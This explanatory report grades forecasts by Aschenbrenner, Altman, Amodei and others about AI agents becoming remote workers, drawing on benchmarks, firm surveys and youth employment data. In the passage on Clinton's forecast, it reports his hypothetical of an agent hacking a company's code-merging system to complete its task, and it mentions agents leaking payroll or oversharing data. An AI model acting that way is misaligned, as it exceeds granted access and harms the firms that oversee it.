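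Aschenbrenner's conversion of tokens into human time has held up badly, however. In XLANG Lab's tests, Opus 4.8 produced about 224,000 tokens per task, which his conversion equates to 37 hours of human work. The tasks took people a median of 1.6 hours, and Opus 4.8 fully completed about a fifth of them. GPT-5.5 used the equivalent of about six hours and completed 13%. The comparison is a little unfair because agents spend many of their tokens operating the computer, but the gap is too big for that to explain all of it. Token counts also measure only how much an agent has written, which can be a great deal even when it has misunderstood the task.

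Extra thinking mostly produced partial progress. Opus 4.8 used six times as many tokens as GPT-5.5 but scored only about five points higher on partial credit. Success also depended heavily on task length. The stronger models the lab compared by task length completed 20–24% of tasks that take a person less than 45 minutes and none that take more than 163 minutes. These models devoted less than 7% of their effort to recovering from mistakes and repairing them, the skill Aschenbrenner hoped a little training would supply.

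Those models date from the first half of 2026, and the limit has probably moved since, because Opus 5 completes about twice as many tasks overall. METR's time horizons are a better guide to this trend than token counts. On Agents' Last Exam, another test of long professional workflows, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6.2 Astra in first place with a pass rate of 47.5%. Agents can now work unattended for days, which very few people outside the AI companies expected in 2024, but they can't yet be relied on to finish their tasks.

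### The objection that the step was too large

Aschenbrenner gave little detail on the most important step in turning a chatbot into an agent, which was keeping the model on track. Thinking for a million tokens is useful only if the model doesn't lose track of the task or get stuck, as models did in 2024. He acknowledged in a footnote that fixing this would take a new kind of training, because the internet has almost no records of everything a person thought during a month-long project.

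In *AI Timelines and National Security*, a Lawfare article published two months after the essays, Kannegieter (2024) argued that internet access does not teach a model which information to trust, and that step-by-step reasoning helps only if the model picks the right steps and gets each one right. A research agent that makes up even a small share of its findings, and then builds on them, will soon produce nonsense. Kannegieter noted that the word "hallucination", meaning a plausible-looking fabrication, appears only once in the essays' 165 pages.

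The part of this objection about reasoning failed quickly. Kannegieter held that language models cannot reason, citing the ARC puzzles, on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%. Astra scores 98.5% on the original ARC set. The part about reliability has held up better. XLANG Lab's agents carried out individual actions well but dropped instructions, missed messages, guessed when they should have asked, and didn't check their work.

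Aschenbrenner acknowledged that "the error bars are large", that companies might run out of training data, and that unhobbling might stop at "expert chatbots, rather than expert coworkers". He also argued that if the rapid growth of the 2020s didn't produce AGI within five to ten years, AGI might be a long way off. Kannegieter complained that much more definite headlines obscured these caveats. That criticism of the presentation is fair, but the caveats still count when scoring the forecast. If no AI co-worker exists at the end of 2027, Aschenbrenner will have made a moderate error in writing "strikingly plausible" and a serious one in writing "we are on course".

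### The "sonic boom"

Aschenbrenner also thought that fitting weaker agents into companies, tedious work he called "schlep", might take longer than the unhobbling. In that case, true drop-in workers, which need almost no integration, would arrive while many firms were still integrating the weaker agents. The economic value of AI would then jump, an effect he compared to a sonic boom.

Using agents has so far required plenty of schlep, or tedious integration work, from companies. The shop in Anthropic's office stopped losing money largely after people gave the agent better records and stricter procedures. Astra reached some customers through Devin, whose maker, Cognition, added the model on launch day to software it had already built around earlier models. OpenAI left Astra off by default on ChatGPT's Enterprise plan at launch, so an administrator had to switch it on.

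As agents get better at using computers, they should take less work to integrate. TechRadar points out that a company may not need custom connectors if the agent can operate its existing software through the screen. That would remove much of the technical integration work, as Aschenbrenner expected.

The need for permission is harder to remove. An agent with a bookkeeper's access can leak the payroll or delete the accounts. OpenAI tests for accidents of this kind, such as sharing a dashboard too widely, and acknowledges that companies need confidence in how an agent will act before they let it into their systems. On test cases chosen to provoke such behaviour, Astra had unintended outcomes 2.4% of the time, down from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Firms rely on references, contracts and long experience when giving a new employee access, and they are still working out the equivalents for an agent.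 Some of that work would remain even if the agent were as capable as the employee.

The claim about weaker agents has therefore held up, but nobody can test the claim about a true drop-in worker until one exists. The theory is also convenient for Aschenbrenner, because it predicts slow adoption until the jump. Weak adoption in 2026 shouldn't count against his forecast or as evidence for the jump.

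### Three audits of the essays

Three people have publicly checked the essays' predictions. In June 2025 Nathan Delisle compared their numbers with public data. He found that computing power was growing and algorithms were improving at roughly the predicted pace, although some leading models had used less computing power than the trend implied. AI revenue was a few months behind the prediction. Delisle left open whether this progress would produce the expected abilities.

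In *How did Leopold do?*, a broader review published in March 2026, Harris found that investment and algorithmic efficiency were ahead of the forecast. Models had broadly met expectations on benchmarks but had not made the shocking leap Aschenbrenner described. The review deals more directly with the remote worker than the other audits do. Harris reported that tool use was on track, that the "drop-in coworker" had not arrived, and that companies' trouble with integration fitted Aschenbrenner's prediction about schlep.

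In *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (June 2026), Edison rated three of Aschenbrenner's predictions on track, one wrong, two open and two too early to grade.

The reviewers disagreed about Aschenbrenner's worst mistake. Harris first said it was revenue, since Aschenbrenner expected one company to reach an annual rate of $100 billion by mid-2026 and the best figure in March was $60 billion. A reader replied that missing by less than a factor of two, with months to go, wasn't bad, and Harris softened the wording. Edison chose the prediction that freely available models would fall behind, because they were only a few months from the frontier. Harris thought recent progress in software engineering had made AGI by 2027 credible again, while Edison left the question open because no AI had yet carried out research from start to finish on its own.

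The audits are less independent than they look. Harris had the AI model Claude do the substantive analysis, and Edison, who had read both earlier audits, also relied heavily on Claude. The audits' firmest findings concern money, chips and benchmarks, which were the inputs to Aschenbrenner's argument. Even if he was right about all of them, his forecast of an AI co-worker by 2027 could still be wrong.

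### A market on the claim

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, set up a prediction market on this forecast on Manifold, called *Will we develop Leopold's 'drop-in remote AI workers' by end of 2027?* Manifold users trade mostly with play money, and the market price can be read as their estimate of the probability. It was 54% in September 2024, 63% at the end of November, and 61% in mid-December. Traders set these prices before any of the agents tested above existed, so they show only what people expected in 2024.

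The market pays out if the public knows by 24 December 2027 that someone has created roughly the worker Aschenbrenner described, even if a company uses it only internally. If Aschenbrenner says it has or hasn't happened, Mowshowitz will accept his word. One trader pointed out that this lets Aschenbrenner influence how his own forecast is judged, and another said their estimate would drop from about 60% to about 50% if Mowshowitz decided alone. Traders also disagreed about what would count. Some wondered whether an AI software engineer, which would be much easier to build than a worker for any remote job, would be enough. One expected companies to keep detailed written descriptions of each role for their agents and to patch those descriptions as mistakes came up, and doubted that such a worker could be called "drop-in".

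### The mark, with a year to go

| Claim | Level | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Models master GPQA within a generation or two | Ability | Met |
| Something like a drop-in remote worker exists by the end of 2027 | Ability | Not yet due |
| Models can do the work of an AI researcher or engineer by 2027 | Ability | Not yet due |
| AI can automate basically all remote jobs by 2027 | Ability | Not yet due |
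| The drop-in worker causes a sudden jump in economic value | Effect | Not yet due (no date given) |

For the second claim to come true, an agent would have to join an ordinary team and do a whole job with no more supervision than a new employee gets. It would have to finish projects that take a person weeks, without someone breaking them up or checking every result, and still apply in its third month what a colleague explained in its first. Testing this would take at least three months, so the agent would probably have to start by September 2027.

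A convincing AI co-worker will most likely appear first at an AI company, because these companies have the newest models and software gives an agent quick feedback on its mistakes. An AI engineer at one of them would probably satisfy the softer forecast about AI research, and perhaps Mowshowitz's market too. The claim about all remote jobs would also require convincing AI workers in bookkeeping, design, customer support and hundreds of other occupations within the same year. That looks very unlikely, since the best agents still leave about half of their long office tasks unfinished.

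## OpenAI's forecast that agents would join the workforce in 2025

Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, expected an AI co-worker by the end of 2027. Seven months after he published that forecast, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), suggested that a more limited version might arrive much sooner. In *Reflections*, a blog post from the start of January 2025, he wrote that during the year "we may see the first AI agents 'join the workforce'" and that they might materially change what companies produce.

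The first half of that forecast is modest, because a handful of agents in a single occupation would count as "the first". The second half is much more ambitious, since an agent that speeds up one department may not noticeably change the output of the whole company.

Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, was more confident, but about simpler tasks. In Davos on 21 January, he said he thought 2025 would be the year ChatGPT went from answering questions to "doing things in the real world for you", according to Axios' *2025 is the year of AI agents, OpenAI CPO says* (2025). He said agents would soon take over chores such as filling out forms and getting restaurant reservations, adding, "We're going to be able to do that, no question."

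### The co-worker Altman had in mind

In February, Altman described such an agent in more detail in *Three Observations*. His example was a software engineering agent that could do most of what an engineer with a few years' experience at a top company could, on tasks of up to a couple of days. It would need "lots of human supervision and direction", would not have the biggest new ideas and would be surprisingly bad at some things. He asked readers to imagine a thousand or a million of these junior colleagues, and then such agents in every field of office work.

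He said agents would "eventually" reach this level and gave no date. He also expected people to spend 2025 mostly as they had spent 2024, which is hard to reconcile with a material change in what companies produce.

An agent that needs so much supervision falls well short of a drop-in remote worker. Altman's description of it is still the fairest standard for judging his January forecast, because he wrote it five weeks later to explain the kind of worker he meant.

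Others soon dropped Altman's hedge. He had written that "we may see" these agents in 2025, but The Information's *What Went Wrong With OpenAI's Year of Agents?*, a review of how the forecast turned out, reports that he "expected" them that year. People in the experiments on "can" and "possible" made much the same mistake.

### Operator and ChatGPT agent

OpenAI released its first general agent, Operator, two days after Weil spoke in Davos. At first only US subscribers on the $200-a-month plan could use it. Operator used a web browser roughly as a person does, looking at the page, clicking, scrolling and typing. In February OpenAI added Deep Research, which searched the web and wrote long reports on what it found.

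The two teams then built ChatGPT agent together, and OpenAI launched it in July. Isa Fulford, a member of the team, told the investment firm Sequoia Capital that the agent had a virtual computer. It could search and read quickly with a text browser, then switch to a visual browser like Operator's when a site required clicking or dragging. The Information gives building a financial model and buying the ingredients for a dinner party as examples of its intended uses.

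According to The Information's source, ChatGPT agent peaked at about four million paying users a week around its launch, or 11% of the 35 million people then paying for ChatGPT. Within a few months, it had fewer than one million. OpenAI also halved its forecast of 2025 revenue from agents, to $1.4 billion.

The company had wanted 10% of ChatGPT's weekly users to use the agent. ChatGPT had about 680 million weekly users at the time, so the goal was about 68 million people, nearly twice the number of paying customers. If the goal covered only subscribers, the agent met it briefly at launch and then lost at least three-quarters of its users.

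These numbers show that people didn't come back, possibly for more than one reason. The source said that people didn't quite know what to do with a general-purpose agent that uses a browser. Poor performance probably also played a part. In one case, ChatGPT agent spent fourteen minutes trying and failing to choose a value from a drop-down menu on a property website. Weil had promised this kind of form-filling, although a single anecdote can't show how often the agent failed at it.

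### Codex

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, did much better. The company released it in May 2025, reusing the name of a 2021 code-writing model. As LeadDev describes it, Codex first works out how a company's existing code fits together. It can then write, test and debug new code, using much the same tools as a human developer.

*Congratulations, Robot. You've been promoted*, by the investor Tunguz, collects figures from OpenAI's October 2025 developer conference. By then, 92% of the company's technical staff used Codex every day, and they submitted 72% more pull requests (proposed changes to the code) than colleagues who didn't use AI. The daily use is impressive five months after release, but OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers. The pull request figure is weaker evidence, because very few technical staff were left to compare the Codex users with, and the most productive engineers may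 also have been the keenest on the new tool. More pull requests also may not mean a better product.

At the same event, an engineering lead announced that Codex was "now a senior engineer". Altman had been more careful in June, when he compared AI to an intern who could work for a couple of hours. According to Fortune (2025), he said AI would "at some point" resemble an experienced engineer who could work for a couple of days.

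METR's tests suggest that Altman's version was closer. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post by a METR researcher, reports that the best model METR had measured by the start of 2026, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded about half the time on software tasks that would take a person around five hours. If success fell with task length as steeply as in the earlier worked example of a time horizon, a model with a five-hour horizon would finish only about a quarter of tasks that take a couple of working days, or about sixteen hours. Such an agent could still be very useful to an employer, provided an engineer chose its tasks and checked the results.

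That limit was moving quickly. The same METR researcher published forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, and a month later considered those about software engineering much too conservative.

### The argument over 2025

Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and work, gave the best-known negative verdict in a New Yorker article at the end of the year. In a summary on his own site, *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?*, he wrote that none of what OpenAI's leaders had talked about had happened. He argued that no kind of work other than programming had gained an equivalent of Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code, and that ChatGPT agent was nowhere near ready to take over major parts of people's jobs. He concluded that nobody yet knew how to build the promised digital employees.

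Newport quoted two people in support. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, told him that the technology behind these agents would never do what was promised. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the industry had predicted too much and preferred to speak of a decade of agents.

OpenAI's side replied that coding alone made the forecast come true. In June 2025, Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that the year had already seen the arrival of agents that do "real cognitive work", and that writing code would never be the same. Weil later took charge of OpenAI's science team and predicted that 2026 would be for science what 2025 had been for software engineering (The Decoder, *2026 will be for science what 2025 was for software engineering*). *Altman sets out OpenAI roadmap for future AI co-workers* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Altman told developers in January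 2026 that engineers were moving from writing code by hand to directing models that write it.

Newport accepted that coding agents were very good but gave the forecast no credit for them, perhaps partly because he dated Claude Code and Codex to "previous years". But Anthropic released Claude Code and OpenAI released Codex in 2025, the year the forecast covered. The reply is therefore reasonable on the wording alone, since Altman wrote of the "first" agents, and agents that programmers use every day could well be the first.

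The reply does not support Weil's forecast, which was about ordinary ChatGPT users and their errands. Most of those users stopped using the agent. The reply supports the claim about companies' output only if faster programming changed what companies produced.

Newport's point about other kinds of work was strong at the end of 2025. Coding suits agents unusually well because they can test a program by running it, and because software teams already keep lists of bugs and requested features, so people know what to ask for. A commenter on Newport's post argued that AI companies also had more to gain from coding agents, since executives buy them to make whole departments more efficient, while browsing agents mostly help consumers and junior staff.

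### New agents in 2026

The gap Newport described began to close within weeks. In January 2026 Anthropic released Cowork, which lets Claude work through a folder of the user's documents much as Claude Code works through a folder of code. Around the same time OpenClaw, a free AI agent that people run on their own computers, became very popular. Another reader of Newport's post, who had previously agreed with him, wrote that OpenClaw had changed their mind and that they now thought agents could replace some workers within a few years.

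OpenAI released a desktop app for Codex in February and a new model, GPT-5.3-Codex, days later. LeadDev noted that developers still lacked many of the tools needed to direct large numbers of coding agents efficiently. Altman's picture of a thousand junior colleagues depends on such tools, since an engineer can't read everything a thousand agents write.

General agents also improved at the kinds of work ChatGPT agent had failed at. Marcus's "never" already looks wrong for simple computer work, given GPT-5.4's results on short desktop tasks, but the best agents still failed about half of the longer office tasks.

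### How many firms use agents

Statistical agencies have good figures on how many firms use AI, but these are much less informative about agents. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they used AI in any of their functions in the previous two weeks. Its examples of AI include machine learning and voice recognition as well as virtual agents, so a dentist who uses dictation software could answer yes. Willison (2026) charts the results by firm size in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* and explains that the Bureau sends the survey to 200,000 businesses every two weeks. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by the consultancy Kent Applied, tracks the total for all firms.

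In Britain, the national statistics office (ONS) runs a similar survey of firms with at least ten employees. *Rising AI Optimism, Untapped Potential* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, gives its main figures. Finland's statistics office, Tilastokeskus, published its 2026 results in late November in *Tekoälyteknologioita käytti 55 % yrityksistä vuonna 2026* (2026).

| Firms | Earlier share using AI | Latest share using AI |
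|---|---|---|
| US, all sizes | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (early October 2026) |
| US, 250 or more employees | About 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (early October 2026) |
| UK, 10 or more employees | 12% (autumn 2023) | 35% (June 2026) |
| Finland | 38% (2025) | 55% (spring 2026) |

The rows are not comparable with each other because the agencies ask different questions of different firms. Even the American series has a break, because the survey question changed. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services until November 2025, by which time the share of firms answering yes had risen from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10%. There may be another break, because since 19 October 2026, under an executive order, the Bureau has asked firms about "Super Intelligence", with a note that this used to be called artificial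 intelligence.

FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) reports a higher figure, with more than half of US businesses paying for an AI product by September 2026. The data seem to come from Ramp, a corporate card provider whose customers are probably quicker to buy software than the average firm.

The most useful official figure on businesses' use of agents comes from the UK government's *AI Adoption Research*, though it is already old. According to the research firm Technopolis, the survey covered 3,500 businesses between February and May 2025. Of the businesses surveyed, 16% used some form of AI. Only 7% of those AI users used agents, compared with 85% that used AI to process or generate text. About 1% of all firms therefore used agents, an estimate that may rest on the answers of a few dozen businesses.

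If only 7% of the American firms using AI in late 2026 had agents, as in Britain in early 2025, they would make up a little under 2% of all American firms. The true share is almost certainly higher, since the British survey took place before OpenAI had released Codex or ChatGPT agent. It can't be above 25%, because no more firms than that use AI at all on the Census Bureau's measure. In a report covered in October by *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (Hale, 2026), OpenAI said agent use was rising across Europe but still behind other markets. OpenAI sells agents, so its report is weaker evidence than an official survey, but the rise is believable.

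Firms also appear to use AI more for text than for independent work. In Finland 44% of firms used AI to analyse written text, while 29% used it to generate language or program code. In publishing, telecoms and IT, 96% of firms used AI, compared with 32% in construction. In Britain the number of different AI technologies that firms use has hardly changed since 2023, so many new users may have added little more than a chatbot.

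None of these figures measures how closely people check what agents do. The closest is that only 27% of Finnish firms had documented rules or practices for using AI, about half as many as used it. This is an imperfect guide, since firms may review every result without written rules or ignore the rules they have. But a company that gave an agent a new employee's duties would normally have to write down what the agent may do alone and what needs approval, and most firms don't seem to have done this.

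### Did companies' output change?

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on output. Published in February, soon after the forecast's deadline, it surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the US, Britain, Germany and Australia. 69% of the firms used AI, but nine in ten executives reported that it had not affected productivity or employment at their own firm over the previous three years. More than two-thirds of the executives used AI regularly, for an average of only an hour and a half a week.

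The executives' answers covered every kind of AI. If AI had no visible effect at a firm, agents alone are unlikely to have had a material one. Executives could overlook a small gain, though, and coding agents may have made a real difference at some of the remaining tenth of firms.

They expected more from the following three years, predicting on average that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%. Spread evenly, the output gain is less than 0.3% a year, which most companies could not distinguish from an ordinary change in demand. Those predictions predate most of the agents released in 2026 and may turn out too low, but in August 2026 CMS still judged that tangible efficiency gains had yet to appear in Britain.

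### The forecast at two dates

The forecast was for 2025, so it should be judged by the marks for December 2025. The last column shows the mark each claim would have received if the deadline had been a year later.

| Claim | Level | December 2025 | With a deadline of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT does errands such as forms and bookings | Ability | Partly met | Met |
| The first agents join the workforce in software | Ability and trust | Partly met | Met |
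| The first agents join the workforce in other office jobs | Ability and trust | Missed | Partly met |
| Agents materially change the output of companies | Effect | Missed | Missed |

Altman's forecast that agents would join the workforce was a general one, not divided by occupation. It was partly met in December 2025, because agents had joined the workforce in software, which is one occupation out of many. A year later it would still be partly met, but with much stronger evidence.

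The forecast's grade for software depends on using Altman's own standard, a closely supervised junior colleague. At the end of 2025, agents did a good deal of engineers' work but were not yet reliable on tasks that take a couple of days. By late 2026, they could work for days on loosely defined engineering projects, at least in Anthropic's own tests of Fable 5.2. By the stricter standard of a drop-in remote worker, the forecast for software would still be only partly met, because engineers choose the work and are responsible for it.

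During the extra year, usable agent products appeared for other office jobs, and agents' test results improved greatly. There was still no good evidence that employers let agents hold these jobs, so that mark is based mainly on the agents' ability.

The mark for output in December 2026 is the least certain of the eight. Software companies may well be producing more because of agents, and official surveys would be slow to show this. For companies in general, there is no sign yet of a material change in output.

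Because Altman said "may", his misses should count only lightly against him, and he deserves little credit for the part that came true. Weil made a firmer forecast. His "no question" applied to what agents would "soon" be able to do, which leaves some room on the date, but he also named 2025 as the year ChatGPT would start doing things for people. It did, but most of the people who tried using it this way had stopped by the end of the year.

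## Anthropic's forecasts of virtual employees and lost office jobs

Two leaders of Anthropic made more specific predictions than Altman. Between October 2024 and May 2025, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, predicted how soon AI would outdo people at any work done on a computer and write almost all code, and how many office jobs might be lost. Jason Clinton, the company's chief information security officer, predicted AI employees with their own logins.

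| Forecast | Made | Due | Level | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Powerful AI" could come as early as 2026 (Amodei) | October 2024 | End of 2026 | Ability | Not yet due |
| AI can do any remote work in two to four years, with 70–80% confidence (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2027 to March 2029 | Ability | Not yet due |
| AI writes 90% of the code in three to six months (Amodei) | March 2025 | September 2025 | Ability and trust | Partly met |
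| AI may write essentially all of the code in twelve months (Amodei) | March 2025 | March 2026 | Ability and trust | Missed, with little weight |
| Virtual employees begin to appear on company networks within a year (Clinton) | April 2025 | April 2026 | Ability and trust | Partly met |
| Half of entry-level white-collar jobs could go in one to five years (Amodei) | May 2025 | May 2026 to May 2030 | Effect | Not yet due |

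### Powerful AI

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay about the good that AI might do, Amodei defined "powerful AI" as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. It would also have every tool a remote worker has, and use them better than the most capable people do. It could carry out tasks lasting days or weeks "in the way a smart employee would", asking questions when needed. Millions of copies could run at once, at 10 to 100 times human speed. This definition covers much more than a drop-in remote worker. Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer.

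Amodei was firmer at a Council on Foreign Relations event in March 2025. According to the transcript, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he was 70 or 80% confident that models would manage "any remote work that humans do" in another two, three or maybe four years. Like Aschenbrenner, he argued that a trend would continue. Models had improved steadily as companies trained them with more computation and data, and in 2019 the same trend had led him to expect that models would be writing code and earning billions of dollars within five years.

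That version is better to score because it has a date and a probability. If such a model exists by March 2029, a 75% forecast gets a Brier score of about 0.06. Otherwise, it gets about 0.56.

In January 2026 Amodei restated the forecast in *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay on the dangers of AI. He wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, as he had said in the earlier essay. When he wrote "as early as 2026" in October 2024, that was one to two years away. Fifteen months later, the same interval put the earliest date in 2027. A forecast that always stays a year or two ahead can never be proved wrong, though a single shift like this is weak grounds for criticism. Amodei also set an upper limit, writing that AI would be better than people at essentially everything within a few years if the trend held.

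The original forecast's date, 31 December, is less than four weeks away. AI already meets the part of the definition about proving unsolved theorems. But the best agents still leave about half of their long office tasks unfinished, so a model that beats the most capable people at everything done on a computer almost certainly won't arrive by then. Missing the date will be only weak evidence against the forecast, because "as early as" gives only the earliest date.

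### Ninety percent of the code

At the same event, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and might be writing essentially all of it in twelve.

He didn't say whose code he meant. He introduced the claim with "we are finding", where "we" could mean Anthropic, but most listeners would have taken "the code" to mean software in general.

The forecast was roughly right for Anthropic itself. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported in January 2026 that AI did 90% of the programming behind the company's products, including its models. The article doesn't explain how this share was measured, and Amodei's own essay, published the same day, uses only the vaguer phrase "much of the code". The figure came four months after the September 2025 deadline, but a share that high takes time to build up, so AI was probably writing a large part of Anthropic's code by then.

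Outside Anthropic, most figures are for how many people use AI tools rather than how much code AI writes. For example, 92% of OpenAI's technical staff use Codex every day, but AI could be writing almost any share of their code. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but these companies are not typical of the software industry. There is no sign that AI wrote anywhere near 90% of code across the industry in September 2025, so the forecast is only partly met.

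Even if the 90% figure were correct, AI could be doing a much smaller share of an engineer's job. Suppose an engineer works 40 hours a week, spending 12 of them writing code and the other 28 deciding what to build, reviewing colleagues' work, finding out why something broke and talking to people. An agent that writes 90% of the code frees 10.8 hours, but the engineer needs 4 hours to check the result. The agent therefore saves 6.8 hours, or 17% of the working week.

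The saving is ws − c, where w is the fraction of the job spent writing code, s is the fraction of that time the agent frees, and c is the extra time spent checking, as a fraction of the job. With w = 0.3, s = 0.9 and c = 0.1, the saving is 0.3 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.17, or 17% of the job. If the agent wrote all of the code instead of 90%, the saving would rise by only three percentage points.

The saving is smaller if the agent writes the easy parts. If the tenth of the code left to the engineer takes half the writing time, the agent frees 6 hours, and the engineer saves only 2 hours, or 5% of the week, after checking the agent's code. An agent can also write 90% of the code without saving any time, if the engineer still writes the usual 100 lines and the agent adds 900 lines of tests that nobody would otherwise have written.

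These numbers are invented, and they may understate what agents did by late 2026, because coding agents also find bugs and run tests. The share of code that agents write doesn't measure the hours this would save on other duties.

Amodei made much the same distinction, saying that a programmer would still have to specify an app's purpose, its overall design and how it fits with other code, and judge whether it was secure. He thought AI would make programmers more productive as long as such tasks remained, but that eventually "all those little islands will get picked off". OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026), which covers 921 occupations, gives further reasons why an occupation can survive the automation of many of its tasks. Customers may want a person, an institution may need someone to be accountable, and cheaper work may raise demand enough for employment to grow.

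The distinction also matters for predicting how fast AI will progress. In January 2026 Amodei argued that AI was already speeding up Anthropic's work on its next models because it wrote so much of the company's code. In the example above, an engineer who has AI write 90% of the code finishes a week's work about 20% faster. Anthropic's actual gain may be much larger, but it can't be measured by the share of code AI writes.

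### A colleague with a password

Clinton's forecast appeared on 22 April 2025 in Axios' *Anthropic warns fully AI employees are a year away* (2025). In the reporter's words, Anthropic expected virtual employees "to begin roaming corporate networks in the next year", a much weaker claim than the headline. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic to rapidly expand communications team* (2025) reported Clinton as saying that such employees would become more common within the year.

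Clinton's virtual employee would have its own memories, role in the company, and corporate accounts and passwords. It would also have far more autonomy than agents had then; an ordinary agent in a security team responded to one kind of alert. He warned that companies didn't know how to secure such an employee's account, how much of the network to open to it, or who should answer for what it did. An agent might work for a couple of weeks and then, to complete its task, hack the system that tests and merges the company's new code. A person would face punishment for that, he said, but "who's responsible for an agent" that did it?

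Each of the features existed somewhere by April 2026. The agents that ran Anthropic's office shop and Andon Market had roles, notes and a corporate card between them. Separate logins were the easiest to provide because companies already gave them to software. The security company Okta had released a platform for protecting such "non-human identities" before Clinton spoke.

The features rarely came together in a product an ordinary company could buy. Anthropic's own Cowork acts for a single user, which makes it more like an assistant than a colleague. Companies also limited what AI could do alone. *The AI and labor landscape 2026*, a report for S&P Global by De Lima, Johnston and Malin (2026), gives figures from 908 organisations that had invested in AI. In about half of these organisations' recent projects, AI only supplied information or recommended an action, while about a fifth aimed at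 full autonomy.

By December 2026 agents could work for days and search much longer records, so their autonomy and memory had both improved. But they had no more responsibility than before, and people still had the final say when Luna recommended a dismissal. Some companies may also resist treating software as staff. In 2024 Lattice, which makes performance-management software, said AI bots should have places on company organisation charts, but backed down after complaints.

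Futurism's *Tall Tales* (2026) revisited the forecast on its first anniversary and retold it as a claim about big companies around the world, a standard it failed to meet. As Axios first reported it, Clinton's forecast required only that virtual employees begin to appear. A few experimental shops arguably meet that standard, so "partly met" seems fair. Anthropic itself still planned to grow conventionally that year. In May 2025, its head of communications told Axios that the team would hire enough people to triple in size by the end of the year.

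### Young workers in exposed jobs

Later that month Amodei warned that AI could wipe out about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) cite the warning in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* as part of the debate they aim to inform. They used monthly records up to September 2025 from ADP, the largest payroll software provider in the United States, and sorted occupations by how exposed their tasks are to AI.

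Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the exposed occupations fell 16% relative to the less exposed ones. If the less exposed jobs had grown by 10%, for example, exposed jobs would have needed to shrink by only about 8% to produce that gap. Experienced workers' employment held steady. Companies adjusted mainly by employing fewer young people, with little change in pay. The falls were concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and were weaker or absent where people mostly work alongside it.

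The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) extends the study to April 2026. It follows 25,000 firms that stayed with ADP for five years. When ChatGPT came out in November 2022, these firms employed 4.6 million workers with a known occupation. The lab divides more than 730 occupations into five groups by exposure to AI.

| Growth in employment per year since November 2022 | Most exposed group | Least exposed group |
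|---|---|---|
| Workers of all ages | 1.1% | 2.0% |
| Workers aged 22–25 | −3.8% | 2.0% |

Compounded over those 41 months, the changes amount to a loss of about 12% of young workers in the most exposed occupations and a gain of 7% in the least exposed. The lab reports that this gap had grown since the original paper and that there were faint signs of it among workers up to age 34.

Losing 12% of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed group of occupations would cut total employment by only about a third of one percent, assuming young workers were spread across occupations like everyone else. That age group was 7.4% of the sample, and the most exposed occupations had 38.3% of the sample's jobs, so about 2.8% of the sample would be both young and highly exposed.

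The fall in young people's employment in exposed occupations is also far from half. At 3.8% a year, employment would reach half its November 2022 level around 2040. To get there by May 2030, it would have to fall by about 13% a year from now on, more than three times as fast. This is a rough guide to how much worse job losses would have to get, because exposed occupations are not quite the same as white-collar ones. Agents have improved enough since early 2026 that a faster fall is possible.

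The same lab tracks twelve signs of a broader transformation. In May 2026, seven showed no evidence of it, three showed mild evidence and two showed strong evidence. One of those two is capital owners' share of national income, which was rising long before ChatGPT. Growth in total factor productivity, or output beyond what extra labour and capital explain, stayed near recent levels. But the lab chose these series to detect explosive economic growth, so they are more relevant to whether powerful AI has arrived than to Amodei's warning about jobs. Companies could stop hiring graduates without the economy growing any faster.

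### Interest rates, remote work and other causes

Young people's job prospects could have worsened for reasons other than AI. US interest rates rose sharply in 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared, and higher borrowing costs hurt fast-growing companies that hire many young programmers. Remote work could also have contributed, because new graduates are harder to train from a distance and many of the jobs most exposed to AI are easy to do from home.

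Brynjolfsson and colleagues addressed the first problem by comparing occupations within the same firm, which removes the effect of shocks to the whole firm. This doesn't fully remove the effect of interest rates, because a firm short of money may cut its junior programmers first. But the result also held when they excluded technology firms and occupations that people can do remotely, and the lab reports that it holds after controlling for interest rates.

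Other researchers, whose work the lab summarizes, disagree about the cause. Humlum and Vestergaard found the same age pattern in Denmark, but firms that encouraged AI use had changed no differently from firms that didn't. If AI were the cause, the firms that encouraged it should have cut more. Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger did find such a difference in the United States, where junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work could explain the fall in junior hiring, and Tucker found that some of the trends may have begun before ChatGPT. The fixed set of firms is also a weakness because it leaves out start-ups, which may be hiring the young people that older firms no longer take on.

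AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, most likely software and customer service, but nobody has convincingly separated its effect from other causes of the fall. Job adverts also show early signs of AI's effect on hiring, according to *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact* (Smith, 2026), written for the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas.

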